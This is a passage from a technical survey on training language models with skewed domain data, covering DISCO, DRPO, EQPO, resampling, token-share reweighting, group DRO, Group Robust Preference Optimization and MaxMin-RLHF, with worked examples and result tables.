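DISCO has the highest average for five of the six models, but Qwen2.5-1.5B gains nothing from it. DISCO beats GRPO in 20 of the 24 pairs of model and mixture, and Dr. GRPO in 22. If each comparison with GRPO were a coin toss, the probability of 20 or more wins would be below one in a thousand. The advantage is therefore probably real, though it is less than half a point for three of the models.

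The large gain for Qwen3-0.6B comes mostly from the mixture in which Natural Questions supplied 75% of the prompts, where the average rose from 34.72% to 44.44%. Film-review accuracy rose from 57.90% to 82.60%, GSM8K from 34.86% to 42.72%, and MATH from 22.34% to 35.70%. All three tests belong to domains that were rare in that mixture.

The film-review figure may be wrong. Its two scores, 57.90% and 82.60%, also appear in the results for runs with only 2,000 prompts, although the GRPO average reported there implies 56.40% rather than 57.90%. Separate training runs would rarely match so exactly, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. If the 4,000-prompt run had no film-review gain, the average improvement for Qwen3-0.6B would be about 3.2 points rather than 4.4.

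With 2,000 prompts, DISCO raised this model's average from 30.50% to 33.97%. More rollouts seemed to reduce the benefit for Llama. On the mixture with 75% mathematics, DISCO improved the average by 3.05 points with two rollouts per prompt and by 0.54 with sixteen.

### How much of the gain is rebalancing

DISCO changes three things at once: the domain weight, the difficulty weight and the missing division. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives the domain weight little credit:

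| Model | GRPO | Domain weight only | Difficulty weight only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.17 | 45.91 | 46.05 | 47.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.97 | 64.99 | 64.73 | 64.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.29 | 26.98 | 27.88 | 27.94 |

Domain weighting alone lowers Qwen2.5-0.5B's average score by 0.26 points, and it adds a mean of 0.15 points across the three models. For Llama, difficulty weighting alone gives nearly the whole gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the two weights complement each other. The Qwen2.5-0.5B result fits this conclusion, since neither weight helps alone but the combination adds 1.63 points. The other two models show no such effect.

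Comparing DISCO with balanced training supports the same conclusion. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, ordinary GRPO averaged 46.74% on balanced data and 46.17% over the skewed mixtures, so the skew lowered the average by 0.57 points. DISCO averaged 47.80% on the skewed mixtures, which is higher than the balanced result and more than would be expected from a method that only undid the skew. If rebalancing could recover at most the 0.57 points, it would explain about a third of DISCO's 1.63-point gain over GRPO on those mixtures.

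Most of the rest comes from the MATH score of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which rose by 5.3 to 7.0 points on every mixture and accounts for 1.26 of the 1.63 points. It rose even when mathematics supplied 75% of the prompts and DISCO was reducing its influence. The twelve MATH scores under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DISCO fall into two clusters, 22.5% to 24.6% and 29.3% to 29.9%. The upper cluster contains all the DISCO runs and two of the four Dr. GRPO runs, although Dr. GRPO uses no domain weights. This pattern would arise if each run either learned or missed something specific, such as the answer format that the checker accepts.

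Apart from MATH, the scores for this model look like modest rebalancing. Averaged over the mixtures in which each domain was rare, DISCO raised scores by 2.1 points on film reviews, 1.1 on GSM8K, and about 0.1 each on Natural Questions and ARC. Natural Questions was always the worst domain, and its average over all four mixtures fell from 14.6% to 14.4%, so worst-domain accuracy did not improve.

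For Llama, the whole gain comes from film reviews, where average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.2%. The combined score on the other four tests hardly changed. Individual film-review scores ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing between positive and negative, to almost 89%. Large swings also occurred without domain weights. On the mixture with 75% ARC, for example, GRPO scored 66.6% and Dr. GRPO 86.1%.

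The runs with two rollouts per prompt isolate the effect of domain weighting better than the ablation does. A prompt contributes a gradient only if one answer is right and the other wrong, so the difficulty weight is always 2 and the standard deviation always 0.5. GRPO then gives advantages of +1 and −1, and DISCO multiplies these by the domain weight. On the mixture with 75% mathematics, Llama's average rose from 20.06% with GRPO to 23.11% with DISCO. This is evidence for domain weighting, but a 15-point change on film reviews alone could produce the same gain, and Llama's film-review scores varied by more than that.

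### What the common domains lose

Reducing a domain's influence can lower its score. On Qwen3-0.6B, when mathematics made up 75% of the data, DISCO lowered the GSM8K score from 58.91% to 55.20% and the MATH score from 43.40% to 41.68%. The ARC score fell by 1.62 points when ARC was the common domain. For the other five models, the common domain's test scores fell in 17 of 25 comparisons, by at most 1.78 points.

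The losses were larger with less data. In the 2,000-prompt runs, the mixture with 75% mathematics lost 5.70 points on MATH and 3.05 on GSM8K, but gained 13.6 on film reviews and 9.9 on ARC. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many users need mathematics. It counts as a clear improvement under an unweighted average over five tests, but Zhou and colleagues list this way of averaging as a limitation of their study.

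They also point out that the experiments needed clear domain labels, covered only four skewed mixtures, and did not examine how the weights interact with the KL penalty or the learning rate. They did not compare DISCO with oversampling or synthetic data for rare domains either.

Every reward came from exact matching, so the difficulty weight would need redesigning for rewards learned from human preferences. In the Bradley-Terry model, rewards of 2 and 1 imply the same preference as rewards of 102 and 101, but their means, and therefore the weights, differ by a factor of almost 70. If the mean were negative, the weight would be too, and training would reinforce the worse answer. The domain weight does not have this problem, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the rewards. But without the division by the standard deviation, domains in which learned rewards vary more would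 have more influence on training.

### Rarity weights in medicine

Clinical data are skewed both by type of examination and by type of patient. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QoQ-Med*, trained a model to diagnose from medical images, heart recordings and text, using 2.61 million examples. Their version of GRPO, domain-aware relative policy optimisation (DRPO), applies weights after the ordinary normalisation, so they do not cancel. The weight for a domain is

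1 / (√N × mean reward)

where N is the number of its prompts in the current batch. DRPO computes a second weight of the same form for clusters of prompts within the domain, multiplies the two, and finally rescales the advantages over the whole batch. The square root is close to DISCO's log weight at moderate skew. With one domain at 75% and three at 8.3%, it gives rare prompts three times the weight of common ones.

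The model is rewarded mainly for matching the correct diagnosis and for marking an image region that overlaps the one in the data, with smaller rewards for format and detail. The main score is macro-F1, which balances missed diagnoses against false ones and averages over diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Over eight kinds of medical image, GRPO scored 0.200, domain weights alone 0.259, and full DRPO 0.286. The advertised 43% gain is over GRPO. The gain is 22% over PPO, which had no rarity weights and scored 0.234.

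Domain weights alone raised F1 from 0.058 to 0.211 on mammograms and from 0.086 to 0.200 on ultrasound, but lowered it from 0.096 to 0.085 on chest X-rays. On pathology, F1 rose from 0.404 to 0.449 with domain weights, then fell to 0.303 when the cluster weights were added. These results are more favourable than those of DISCO's ablation, but the domain weight depends on the mean reward as well as the number of prompts, so it corrects for difficulty and rarity together.

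*EQPO* (Dai, Dai et al., 2025) extends the method to patients' age and sex. An earlier version of the paper called the extended method FairGRPO. The domains are seven datasets with about 280,000 examples in total. Chest X-rays make up 76% of the examples, and the smallest dataset has 362 ultrasound examples. EQPO calculates one weight for each dataset and another for each patient population within it, using the same formula as DRPO. The reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise.

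In the paper's example, one patient population is 100 times as common as another, and only the weight for populations is considered. The rare population has about 1% of the influence under GRPO, and the square-root weight raises this to 9%. DISCO's log weight would give it 6%, and an inverse weight would give it 50%.

Multiplying two square-root weights makes the correction for whole datasets much stronger. Suppose a dataset has N prompts in a batch, divided equally among k populations with the same mean reward m. Each prompt gets the weight

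1 / (√N × m) × 1 / (√(N/k) × m) = √k / (N × m²)

The factor N cancels when the weights are summed over a dataset's N prompts, so the dataset's size does not affect its total weight, as with DISCO's inverse weight. A dataset with a mean reward of 0.3 gets nine times the total weight of one with a mean reward of 0.9. These totals are not effective shares, because prompts in a hard dataset may still produce few nonzero advantages. The paper reports that replacing the square root with N itself made training unstable.

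EQPO reduced the largest difference in F1 between patient populations from 0.092 to 0.053 on QoQ-Med3-8B, while average F1 stayed at about 0.30. On MedGemma-4B the difference fell only from 0.080 to 0.072, though scores improved for 25 of 33 populations. But on QoQ-Med3-8B, the gap between populations in how reliable a positive diagnosis was grew from 16.6 to 22.7 points.

### Reweighting or resampling

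Developers can also correct a skewed mixture by drawing rare prompts more often. Suppose the aim is for domain d to supply a fraction q_d of the gradient, again with equally long gradients. Resampling draws its prompts with probability q_d and gives each a weight of 1. Reweighting keeps the original probability p_d and uses the weight q_d/p_d. Since p_d × q_d/p_d = q_d, the expected gradient is the same:

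q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + q_K g_K

The variance is different. Let v be the variance of the gradient from a single prompt, equal in every domain, and let a batch of B prompts contain each domain in exact proportion. Under resampling, the variance of the batch gradient is v/B. Under reweighting it is

(v/B) × (q₁²/p₁ + q₂²/p₂ + … + q_K²/p_K)

For the mixture with one domain at 75% and three at 8.3%, making all effective shares 25% gives a factor of 2.33, so a reweighted batch of 64 prompts is as noisy as a resampled batch of 27. The log weights give effective shares of about 50% and 16.7%, and their factor is only 1.34, equivalent to a resampled batch of 48. They leave more of the imbalance in place but add far less noise, which is a better theoretical argument for using them than the measured scores provide.

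Very rare domains make the problem worse. If a domain makes up 0.5% of the prompts, about 73% of randly drawn batches of 64 contain none from it. Under reweighting, the model learns nothing from the domain for several batches and then takes one large step. Resampling spreads the same influence over many smaller steps, each computed from the current model.

Resampling also uses computation better. In the example, reweighting spends 75% of the rollouts on one domain and then shrinks that domain's gradient. However, drawing 4,000 prompts equally from the four domains uses each of the 333 prompts in a rare domain about three times and leaves out two thirds of the common domain's 3,000. The repetition is less complete in GRPO, which generates fresh rollouts each time a prompt returns, than in DPO, which reuses the same pairs of answers.

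Experiments comparing the two are scarce. In *EQPO*, Dai and colleagues tested GRPO with resampling on the clinical datasets, averaging over four runs:

| Method | QoQ-Med3-8B, F1 | QoQ-Med3-8B, largest gap | MedGemma-4B, F1 | MedGemma-4B, largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.301 | 0.092 | 0.312 | 0.080 |
| GRPO with resampling | 0.277 | 0.087 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| EQPO | 0.302 | 0.053 | 0.322 | 0.072 |

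Resampling raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points over plain GRPO but lowered average F1. It also did worse than EQPO on both models, which is the opposite of what the variance calculation would suggest. But EQPO also weights by difficulty, so the table does not compare two ways of reaching the same effective shares. A fair test would give both methods the same target shares and the same number of rollouts.

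### When long answers take over

Counting prompts can give the wrong domain share if the loss averages over tokens. The original GRPO loss averages first within each rollout, so a long answer counts as much as a short one. Some later variants average over all tokens in the batch. If mathematics is one of four domains with equal numbers of prompts, but its answers are ten times as long as the others, it supplies 77% of the tokens. Rarity weights based on prompt counts would still be equal across the four domains.

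In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) correct for this while training a generative reward model, a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. They train separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety with GRPO, which rewards a teacher for choosing the labelled answer. A single student model then writes its own critiques, and the teacher for the relevant domain assigns a probability to each token. Training raises the student's probability for a token if the teacher's is higher, and lowers it otherwise.

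Of the tokens that the student generated, 63.3% came from mathematics, 22.0% from code and 14.8% from safety. Their remedy, domain contribution reweighting, multiplies the learning signal for each token by

target share of the domain / measured share of the tokens

If the target were one third for each domain, the weights would be 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. The loss is then the sum of each domain's average loss per token times its target share. Answer length no longer affects a domain's coefficient, and the average weight over all tokens remains 1, so the overall scale of training does not change.

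Su and colleagues trained on 74,000 preference pairs and measured how often the model chose the labelled answer. On a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over four test sets per domain, the correction had this effect:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reweighting | 86.11% | 70.42% | 76.13% | 77.55% |
| With reweighting | 86.02% | 73.85% | 78.60% | 79.49% |

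Code and safety gained 3.4 and 2.5 points, while mathematics lost less than 0.1. This is clearer evidence for domain weighting than DISCO's result, because the ablation changes only the domain weights and uses no difficulty weight. It also comes from preference pairs instead of right-or-wrong rewards. The reward model became better at judging answers, but the ablation does not test whether a language model trained with it would write better ones.

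The correction equalises the coefficients of the losses but not the lengths of the gradients, so a domain with larger gradients can still have a larger effective share. It also works separately within each micro-batch, the part of a batch that the hardware processes at once. If a micro-batch contains no safety examples, the method divides the safety share between mathematics and code. A domain that is often absent therefore receives less than its target share over training. Larger or deliberately mixed micro-batches would reduce this shortfall.

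## Training for the worst-off domain

Rarity weights depend only on how many prompts or pairs each domain has, so they can reduce the influence of the domain where the model does worst. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Natural Questions was still the worst domain for Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 16.6% accuracy, when it supplied 75% of the prompts. DISCO reduces the influence of such a common domain, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) would increase that influence because it weights domains by how badly the model does on them.

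### The largest loss instead of the average

Let L_d(θ) be the average loss on domain d of a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training minimises the sum of these losses weighted by domain share. Group DRO solves a different problem:

minimise over θ the maximum over q of q₁L₁(θ) + q₂L₂(θ) + … + q_K L_K(θ)

Here q₁ to q_K are any non-negative weights that add up to one. The uncertainty set therefore contains every mixture of the domains, including those that consist of a single domain. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so the maximum equals the loss on the worst domain and does not depend on the domain shares.

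For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two domains with losses (θ − 1)² and 4(θ + 1)². Equal weights give θ = −0.6, where the losses are 2.56 and 0.64. Group DRO gives θ = −1/3, where both losses are 1.78. This lowers the largest loss from 2.56 to 1.78 but raises the average from 1.60 to 1.78. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give the same solution, but they depend on the shapes of the two loss curves, so they can't be calculated from the amount of data in each domain alone.

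The idea comes from supervised learning. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied it to classifiers that rely on misleading cues in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photographs of birds placed on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The domains, which the paper calls groups, are the four combinations of bird type and background. An ordinary classifier reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst domain. Other researchers used the same objective to pretrain language models on many topics. In one such method, DoReMi, a small model learns the domain weights, which developers then use to train a larger model.

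### From classification to preference pairs

In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues applied group DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, minimises the largest L_d across domains, where L_d is the DPO loss averaged over the preference pairs in domain d.

The method also adds a description of the domain to every prompt, such as the name of the country whose opinions the model should reproduce. Two populations with opposite preferences can then get different answers to the same question. However, somebody must supply the domain label when the model is in use, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers need domain labels only during training.

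Finding the worst domain exactly would require computing the loss on the whole dataset after every step. The algorithm instead keeps a running weight α_d for each domain and repeats four steps, where N is the total number of pairs, N_d the number in domain d, and η a step size:

1. Draw a domain with probability N_d/N, and then one pair from it.
2. Compute the DPO loss ℓ of that pair and multiply the domain's weight by exp(ηNℓ/N_d).
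3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model with the gradient of ℓ, multiplied by α_d N/N_d.

Ramesh and colleagues describe training for the worst-off domain as a zero-sum game. Training updates the model's parameters to lower the weighted loss and the domain weights to raise it. The weight updates are multiplicative, so a domain's past losses add up in the exponent of its weight. If one domain's loss stays above the others, its weight grows exponentially relative to theirs.

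The algorithm draws from domain d a fraction N_d/N of the time. The factor N/N_d cancels this, so each domain's expected contribution to the exponent is ηL_d per step, whatever the domain's size. Without this factor, a common domain would gain weight because the algorithm drew it more often.

The paper's description of the algorithm omits the minus sign in −log σ. Implementing it as written would make ℓ negative and shrink the weight of the worst domain. The paper's proofs use the negative log-likelihood, as the steps above do.

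### One update, worked through

Suppose the data contain 900 pairs about code and 100 about chemistry, so N/N_d is 1.11 for code and 10 for chemistry. Both weights start at 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and every pair has the initial DPO loss of 0.693.

If both domains start with a weight of 0.5, drawing a code pair multiplies the code weight by exp(0.1 × 1.11 × 0.693) = 1.08. After rescaling, code has a weight of 0.52 and chemistry 0.48. Drawing a chemistry pair instead multiplies the chemistry weight by exp(0.1 × 10 × 0.693) = 2, which gives chemistry 0.67 and code 0.33 after rescaling. Nine code pairs and one chemistry pair bring both weights back to 0.5, as they should when the two domains have equal losses.

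Ten random draws often contain something other than nine code pairs and one chemistry pair. There is a 35% chance that they contain no chemistry pair, in which case the code weight rises to 0.68. There is also a 19% chance that they contain two, which raises the chemistry weight to 0.68. The weights therefore vary between about one third and two thirds even though neither domain is worse off. The chemistry loss estimated from a single draw is ten times the actual loss in one draw out of ten and zero in the rest, and its variance is 81 times that of the code estimate.

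The model's updates are just as uneven. Starting from equal weights, the update multiplies a chemistry pair's contribution by 0.67 × 10 = 6.7 and a code pair's by 0.52 × 1.11 = 0.58, so a chemistry pair has more than eleven times the effect.

A smaller step size makes the weights fluctuate less but respond more slowly. At η = 0.01, one chemistry pair raises the chemistry weight only from 0.5 to 0.517. But if the chemistry loss really were 0.1 higher, the ratio of the two weights would take about 700 steps to double.

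Drawing every domain equally often removes the need for the correction. Ramesh and colleagues analyse both versions, and their error bounds differ only in one factor under the square root. This factor is N divided by the size of the smallest domain when draws follow domain size, and the number of domains K when draws are uniform. In the example these are 10 and 2, so reaching the same bound takes five times as many steps when draws follow domain size. The paper still recommends drawing by size as the most numerically stable version. The bounds describe the worst case, so this recommendation may be right for ordinary data.

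Sampling several domains in each step also reduces the noise. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) draw one domain according to the current weights and the others at random, then divide each observed loss by the probability of drawing that domain. With ten domains and four draws per step, a domain with a weight of 1% has a 34% chance of being drawn, so its loss is multiplied by about 3. With a single draw according to the weights, the factor would be 100. In their bound, drawing r domains per step cuts the number of steps by a factor of r and leaves the total number of samples unchanged. The analysis assumes convex losses, does not involve preference data, and leaves open how to sample when the feedback on a domain is out of date.

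### What the theory guarantees

The guarantees for Group Robust Preference Optimization cover a simplified model in which training adjusts only the weights θ of a final linear layer and the frozen reference model gives every answer the same probability. This policy is called log-linear because the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers is linear in θ, which also makes the DPO loss convex in θ.

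Under these conditions there is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of parameters and weights at which changing the parameters alone cannot lower the weighted loss and changing the weights alone cannot raise it. In the example with losses (θ − 1)² and 4(θ + 1)², the equilibrium is θ = −1/3 with weights of 2/3 and 1/3. Both losses are equal there, so shifting weight between them does not change the weighted loss, and no other θ gives a lower weighted loss with those weights.

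RLHF first fits a reward and then trains the language model to maximise it. The derivation of the robust loss puts the worst case into the first stage. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that changing the second stage as well, so that it maximises the lowest penalised reward of any domain, leaves the loss the same. The exact solution of the penalised objective treats each prompt separately, so it is already the best for every domain. The proof requires one reward function that covers all the domains and a model flexible enough to reach the exact solution. If two populations attach different rewards to the same prompt and answer, and the prompt does not identify the population, the model has to trade off one population's reward against the other's.

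The convergence result also depends on the log-linear assumption and requires the parameters and losses to be bounded. After T steps, the worst-domain loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by an amount proportional to 1/√T, so reducing the excess tenfold may take a hundred times as many steps. This rate applies to the average of the parameters over all training steps, but the algorithm returns the parameters from the last step. The loss is not convex when all the layers of a language model are trained, so the result does not guarantee convergence in that case.

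Pure worst-domain training can sacrifice a great deal of average performance for a small gain on one domain. Ramesh and colleagues therefore also propose a mixed objective:

(1 − χ) × (μ₁L₁ + … + μ_K L_K) + χ × the largest L_d

The developer chooses χ between 0 and 1 and fixed weights μ_d that add up to one. The weight α_d is then replaced by (1 − χ)μ_d + χα_d. With four domains, equal μ_d and χ = 0.6, every domain's weight stays between 10% and 70%. Setting χ = 0 with equal μ_d gives the inverse rarity weight from the previous section, so raising χ shifts the correction from frequency to loss. In a small simulation, raising χ in steps from 0 to 1 lowered the largest loss and raised the average loss. The paper gives no rule for choosing χ.

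### Simulated pairs and survey answers

The simulation has two domains, eight possible answers and 300 preference pairs, and Ramesh and colleagues average the results over 20 runs. The domains' true rewards require different parameter values, so a model that uses the same parameters for both has to compromise. In the size condition, one domain has 80% of the pairs and the other has 20%. In the difficulty condition, the pairs in one domain contain answers that are far apart, while those in the other contain neighbouring answers, which are harder to distinguish.

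The comparison includes DPO with inverse rarity weights, which makes it a direct test of frequency against loss:

| Difference between the domains | Inverse rarity weights | Worst-domain training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size only | Help | Slightly better, or equal |
| Difficulty only | Same as ordinary training | Lower worst-domain loss |
| Size and difficulty | Fall short | Clearly lower worst-domain loss |

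This is the pattern one would expect. When the domains differ only in size, the rare domain is also the worst one, and both methods raise the same weight. The paper shows the results as charts and does not print exact values. It also reports a warning. In one variant of the simulation, a robust method had a lower worst-domain loss than its ordinary counterpart but chose answers with lower true reward, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The method in question was the robust version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

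(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the difference between the two log-ratios that appear in DPO. DPO can always lower its loss by making h larger, while IPO sets a finite target.

The experiment on a real language model also uses IPO. The data come from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. The five domains are Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Ramesh and colleagues turned each question into a preference pair, with the country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. They then trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, five times with each method. The pairs reflect people's opinions on the survey questions, since nobody compared two answers written by a model.

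The robust version had a lower loss and a higher accuracy (the percentage of pairs the model orders correctly) on the worst domain, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst domains. Worst-domain accuracy in the charts is roughly 70% to 75%, so the gain is probably a few points. Its size is uncertain because the test sets are small. Each holds a tenth of a country's questions, about 71 in the largest set and about 31 in the smallest, and an accuracy of 72% on 71 questions has a standard error of 5 points. Testing both methods on the same countries and averaging five runs helps, but doesn't remove this uncertainty.

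The trained models are further from the target than their accuracies suggest. With β = 0.01, the target for h is 50, and every pair starts with a loss of 2,500. The worst-domain test losses in the charts are roughly 1,600 to 2,000. A loss of 1,800 corresponds to a typical distance of 42 from the target, so training had closed only a small part of the initial distance of 50.

During training, the weights rose for the second and fifth domains, which had the lowest accuracy at the start. If the domains are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so inverse rarity weights would have reduced its influence. Ramesh and colleagues did not include such weights in this experiment, so it compares worst-domain training only with ordinary IPO. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the robust runs used twice the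 rate of the others.

### A noisy domain can hold the weight indefinitely

A high loss may mean that the model has much left to learn about a domain. It may also mean that the labels are unreliable. Suppose that 40% of the preference labels in one domain are flipped at random. A model that knows which answer is really better can do no better than give it a 60% chance of winning, and its expected loss is then

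−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673

In a domain with 10% flipped labels, the lowest expected loss is

−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325

An untrained model has a loss of 0.693 in both domains. Training can lower the loss by 0.020 in the noisy domain and by 0.368 in the clean one, but the noisy domain will have the higher loss for almost all of training. Once the noisy domain's loss reaches 0.673, the worst-domain objective cannot fall any further, and it has the same value whether the clean domain's loss is 0.325 or 0.672. At a loss of 0.672, the model gives the better of two answers in the clean domain about a 51% chance of being preferred.

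The multiplicative update makes this worse. Suppose the clean domain's loss is 0.60 when the noisy domain's loss reaches its floor. With a step size of 0.1, the ratio of the noisy weight to the clean weight then grows by a factor of exp(0.1 × 0.073) per step on average. If the clean loss stays at 0.60, the noisy weight is about 1,500 times the clean weight after 1,000 steps. Nearly all of the training effort then goes into the noisy domain, where the model can learn nothing more because the average gradient at the floor is zero.

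Neither experiment above could have exposed the problem, because the answer with the higher true reward is always labelled as preferred in the simulation, and the country's most popular option always is in the survey data. Real annotators are less consistent, and their consistency varies by domain. For example, Wang and colleagues' multilingual annotators gave more judgements near a tie than the other annotators. Genuine disagreement has the same effect as error. If 40% of a population prefers one answer and 60% the other, the floor is again 0.673, although no label is wrong.

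The mixed objective limits how much weight can shift to the noisy domain. With two domains, equal μ_d and χ = 0.6, the clean domain keeps at least 20% of the weight. A more direct remedy is to weight domains by excess loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds that of a separate reference model. Suppose the reference model has losses of 0.675 on the noisy domain and 0.340 on the clean one, and the model in training has losses of 0.680 and 0.600. The noisy domain has the higher loss, but its excess is only 0.005, against 0.260 for the clean domain, so the weight moves to the clean domain, where there is more room to improve.

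Developers need to train a separate reference model on the same preferences, which adds a training run. The frozen copy that DPO already uses won't work because its loss is log 2 on every pair by construction, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of the domains unchanged. The accuracy of the excess loss depends on how well the new reference model estimates the lowest achievable loss in each domain.

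The reference model's loss estimates the achievable loss least reliably in rare domains. Suppose a loss of 0.35 is achievable in chemistry, but the reference model has seen only 100 chemistry pairs and reaches 0.60. When the model in training gets to 0.58, its excess loss is −0.02. The domain then loses its weight even though most of the possible improvement remains, and it is the kind of domain the method is supposed to help. A reference model that has memorised the flipped labels causes the opposite error, because its near-zero training loss makes the noisy domain look improvable again. Measuring the reference losses on held-out pairs avoids this error, but a rare domain has few pairs to spare.

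### Overfitted models may not respond to the weights

A sufficiently large network can fit all its training data, including the rare domains and the wrong labels. If the training loss is zero on every domain, the largest and average losses are both zero, so it makes no difference which one training minimises. The model may still do badly on new examples from a rare domain, but the training loss does not measure this.

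Sagawa and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, on CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and on MultiNLI, where it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These are classification tasks with known answers and involve no preferences. Regularisation means anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. The experiments used a strong penalty on large parameter values, or stopped training early. Worst-domain test accuracy was as follows:

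| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

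With standard regularisation, all the models fitted at least 99% of the training examples in their worst domain. Group DRO then gained nothing on CelebA and 0.7 points on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it gained 16.9 points, even though the models trained with and without it had both fitted the training data completely. The objection therefore does not hold everywhere, because two models can classify every training example correctly and still have learned different rules.

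Regularisation made group DRO's advantage over ordinary training much larger, but partly because it harmed ordinary training. On Waterbirds, early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 9.1 points and lowered that of ordinary training by 53.3. A fairer comparison uses each method's best result, which puts group DRO ahead by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. When both methods used early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower.

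Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds domain, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also tried adding C/√N_d to each domain's training loss before picking the domain with the highest loss, where C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 1, a domain of 100 examples gets an extra 0.10 and a domain of 900 gets 0.03. The objective thus depends on domain size again, this time because training loss is a less reliable guide to test loss when a domain is small.

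How far this applies to preference training depends mainly on how often the model sees each pair. A single pass over a large dataset resembles early stopping, and the loss stays well above zero. The survey experiment is more prone to memorisation because its training set had about 2,000 pairs and its charts run to 30,000 steps, which is at least 15 passes. However, Ramesh and colleagues lowered the learning rate whenever the validation loss stopped improving, and IPO's finite target also discourages extreme fits. DPO has no such target, so once a model has memorised a domain's pairs, the error factor in the DPO gradient is close to zero and a larger weight has little effect.

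A large model can also overfit to label noise. The loss floor of 0.673 applies to new pairs, but the model can go below it on the training pairs by memorising which labels are flipped. Worst-domain weighting pushes the model to memorise them as long as the noisy domain has the largest training loss.

### Several populations, each with its own reward model

Group Robust Preference Optimization requires a domain label on every pair. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start from data in which several populations of annotators are mixed and nobody has recorded who belongs to which. They use expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between two steps. It estimates which population each set of choices most probably came from, and then refits a separate reward model for each population. Reinforcement learning follows, with the objective

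maximise over π the minimum over u of [average of r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ ref)

where r_u is the reward model of population u. This is the full RLHF procedure with a worst case in its second stage. The proposition that made such a worst case redundant does not apply, because here several reward functions judge the same answers to the same prompts.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. A single reward model fits the average of the populations' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. They show that its parameters must differ from the ideal parameters for population u by at least

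ε(1 − share of u) / (4D)

Here D bounds the size of the reward model's features, and ε measures how distinctive the population's preferences are. With two populations, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0 if they always agree. For populations with shares of 70% and 30%, the bound is 2.3 times as large for the minority as for the majority. The bound does not shrink with more data. Another theorem converts it into a minimum loss of reward for a language model trained on the single reward.

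The result shows that a single reward model cannot suit everyone, but the max-min objective may not either, because MaxMin-RLHF also produces one language model for all users. Suppose one population always prefers short answers and the other always prefers long ones, with a reward of 1 for the preferred kind and 0 for the other. A model that writes short answers with probability s gives the populations average rewards of s and 1 − s. The max-min solution is s = 0.5, so each population gets its preferred length half the time. If 70% of users belong to the first population, always writing short answers would satisfy more of them. Telling the model which population is asking, as Group Robust Preference Optimization does, could satisfy all users.

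Chakraborty and colleagues tested max-min RLHF on GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B. In one test on film reviews, most simulated annotators preferred positive texts and a minority preferred concise ones. Ordinary RLHF produced highly positive texts but did not make them concise. The researchers report that the max-min version served both preferences better.

Learned rewards include an arbitrary constant, which makes them hard to compare across populations. Adding 5 to all the rewards of one population would ensure that it hardly ever counted as the worst off. The constants cancel in the DPO loss, so they don't affect comparisons between populations, though the losses still have different noise floors. *MPO* (2025), a later method for combining the preferences of several groups, argues that MaxMin-RLHF is unstable to train because it balances competing objectives, and that it requires a lot of computation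 because it trains several reward models and then runs reinforcement learning.

Some later methods apply the worst-case criterion without further training. In *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, Yoon and colleagues (2024) proposed sampling K answers, scoring each with several reward models, and returning the answer with the highest minimum score. This leaves the language model unchanged but multiplies the computation for every answer by K and requires rewards on a common scale. *Multi-Task GRPO* applied worst-domain weighting to group relative policy optimisation, where the loss no longer indicates how well the model performs on a domain.

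## Robust preference optimisation without domain labels

Group DRO needs a domain label for every pair, and many preference datasets have none. Another form of DRO needs only the pairs themselves. It considers every distribution within a stated distance of the training data and trains for the worst of them:

minimise over θ the maximum of [average loss under Q] over all Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ

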